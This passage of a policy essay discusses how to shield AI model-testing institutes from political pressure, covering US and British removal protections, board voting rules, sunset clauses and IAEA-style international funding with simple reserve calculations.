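A US testing institute might have a better argument for protecting its leaders from dismissal if it had no enforcement power. The Supreme Court left open whether the president must be able to dismiss officials who exercise no executive power. It did not fully define that power, but its examples were making rules for private parties, judging cases within the agency and suing on the government's behalf. An institute that only tested models and published its findings might fall outside the dismissal rule, but probably not if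 its failing grade automatically blocked a release. American lawmakers may therefore have to choose between protecting a tester's leaders and giving it power over developers, which is another reason to keep enforcement in a separate body.

Congress could place the tester in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Only Congress can remove the GAO's head, who serves a single 15-year term. The Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so the tester could report on a model but not ban it. It would also depend on Congress for money. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, although the cut did not become law.

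Britain has more freedom to protect its officials. The head of its National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, and dismissal requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. A director of AISI with the same protection could publish an embarrassing report without worrying about dismissal or reappointment. But a poor director could also stay for years, because weak performance would rarely persuade both Houses to dismiss them.

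The Congressional Research Service also suggests rules on how many members must take part in a decision or support it. For example, if a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and the law requires four votes to ban a model, at least one opposition member must agree to any ban. If the president dismisses both opposition members, the remaining three can't ban any model, including one from a developer the president disfavours.

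If the board were unable to act, developers would be protected, but the public might not be warned of dangers. The law could therefore require four votes to impose a ban, but have test reports published automatically unless four members voted to withhold them. Reports would then come out even if every board seat were vacant, as long as there were still staff to write them.

Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in his separate opinion that Congress may struggle to take back powers it has given to agencies, because a president would probably veto the attempt. If every member voted, 34 senators or 146 representatives could block an override. If the power has an expiry date, however, a majority in either chamber can end it by declining to renew it. Congress set such a date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed at the end of 1984.

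Expiry dates let companies bargain whenever an agency needs a new law, as the FDA's renewals show. Legislators could let the power to block releases expire after five years but make the funding for tests permanent. Developers would still lobby over renewing that power, but they could not threaten the evaluators' salaries at the same time.

### Sharing control among states

An international body would be controlled by many governments instead of one. The IAEA's members must pay for its regular budget, a little over €400 million a year, on a scale based largely on national income. The United States owes about a quarter. A two-thirds majority has to approve the budget, and a state that falls two years behind normally loses its vote.

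Shared control has protected at least one unwelcome finding. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States, the agency's largest funder, soon invaded Iraq anyway, partly over the suspected programme. It later opposed a third term for ElBaradei but found too little support among other members, and the agency's board reappointed him in 2005.

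The United States also put financial pressure on the agency after members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation in 1982, suspending its participation and payments for several months. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the large contributors held the budget to almost no growth above inflation, although the agency's inspection work was expanding.

Late payment can cause trouble even without a political motive. If one state owes a share s of a yearly budget B and everyone else pays on 1 January, the agency's cash lasts

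12 × ((1 − s) × B + W) / B months

where W is the fund it keeps for temporary shortages. With a budget of €400 million, a share of 25 per cent and a fund of €15 million, the money runs out in the middle of October. The American financial year begins on 1 October, and the United States has usually paid near the end of the calendar year. In practice other members pay late too, so the margin is smaller.

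An AI version would probably be less balanced. The United States and China have most of the leading developers and together owe about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget. If the AI body used the UN's scale, these two governments would provide that share of its money and also control access to most of the models. The IAEA's inspectors also depend on states to let them in, and Iran suspended cooperation in 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. The agreement Burnham wants to negotiate would need separate promises of money and access, with a penalty for breaking either.

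A cap on each payer's share of the budget would reduce the pressure any one payer could apply. If a body with reserves R loses a payer that provided a share s of its annual budget B, the reserves can fill the gap for R / (s × B) years. With a budget of $100 million, reserves of $50 million and a cap of 20 per cent, the body could replace any one payer's money for at least two and a half years. A mix of developers' fees, taxes and donations would also make it less likely that all the payers wanted the same result.

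A ceiling on each developer's share of the budget can leave a funding gap. If one developer earned half of the industry's revenue but could pay only a fifth of the budget, others would have to cover the difference, as happened when Europe's profit cap shifted costs between platforms. A ceiling on the total budget would limit the body's growth, but it might also stop the body from keeping up with the models. The CFPB's experience suggests that opponents will try to lower any such ceiling, so the budget also needs a minimum.

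### Protection from politicians and control by voters

Every protection that stops a president from silencing an evaluator also makes it harder for voters to correct that evaluator. Roberts argued that agencies free of presidential control do not become neutral experts and often end up serving Congress. His argument is strongest for bodies that can punish people. If an official can stop a company from selling its product, the public should have some way to remove that official.

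The objection that nobody elected the head of an independent body is weaker when the body mainly supplies information. Voters cannot hold a president responsible for ignoring a danger if the president can suppress the report that describes it, so an independent tester would improve democratic control. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom in which 56 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts to develop safeguards for AI. But Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and people who like independent experts in general may object once those experts block a product they use.

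Elections may also change only one part of the government. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to Ballard Spahr, but the firm thinks the CFPB may not recover its former position until a new president takes office in January 2029. The new majority can hold hearings and refuse to pass budgets, but it cannot choose the CFPB's director, and Trump could veto a higher cap on the agency's funding.

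How strongly a body is protected could therefore depend on what it is allowed to do. Evaluators who only test and publish could have long terms, a secure income and a duty to report. Elected politicians would decide, within limits enforced by courts, how much risk society should accept, and they would answer for any ban. A government could still ignore a correct warning, but it would have to do so in public. An evaluator with mistaken or extreme views could not shut down a company by itself.

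Evaluators still influence policy when they choose what to test. Legislators could reserve part of the money for questions chosen by others, such as consumer groups, regulators and opposition parties. They could also fund a second evaluator with the same access to models, which would cost more but would let voters see where the two disagreed.
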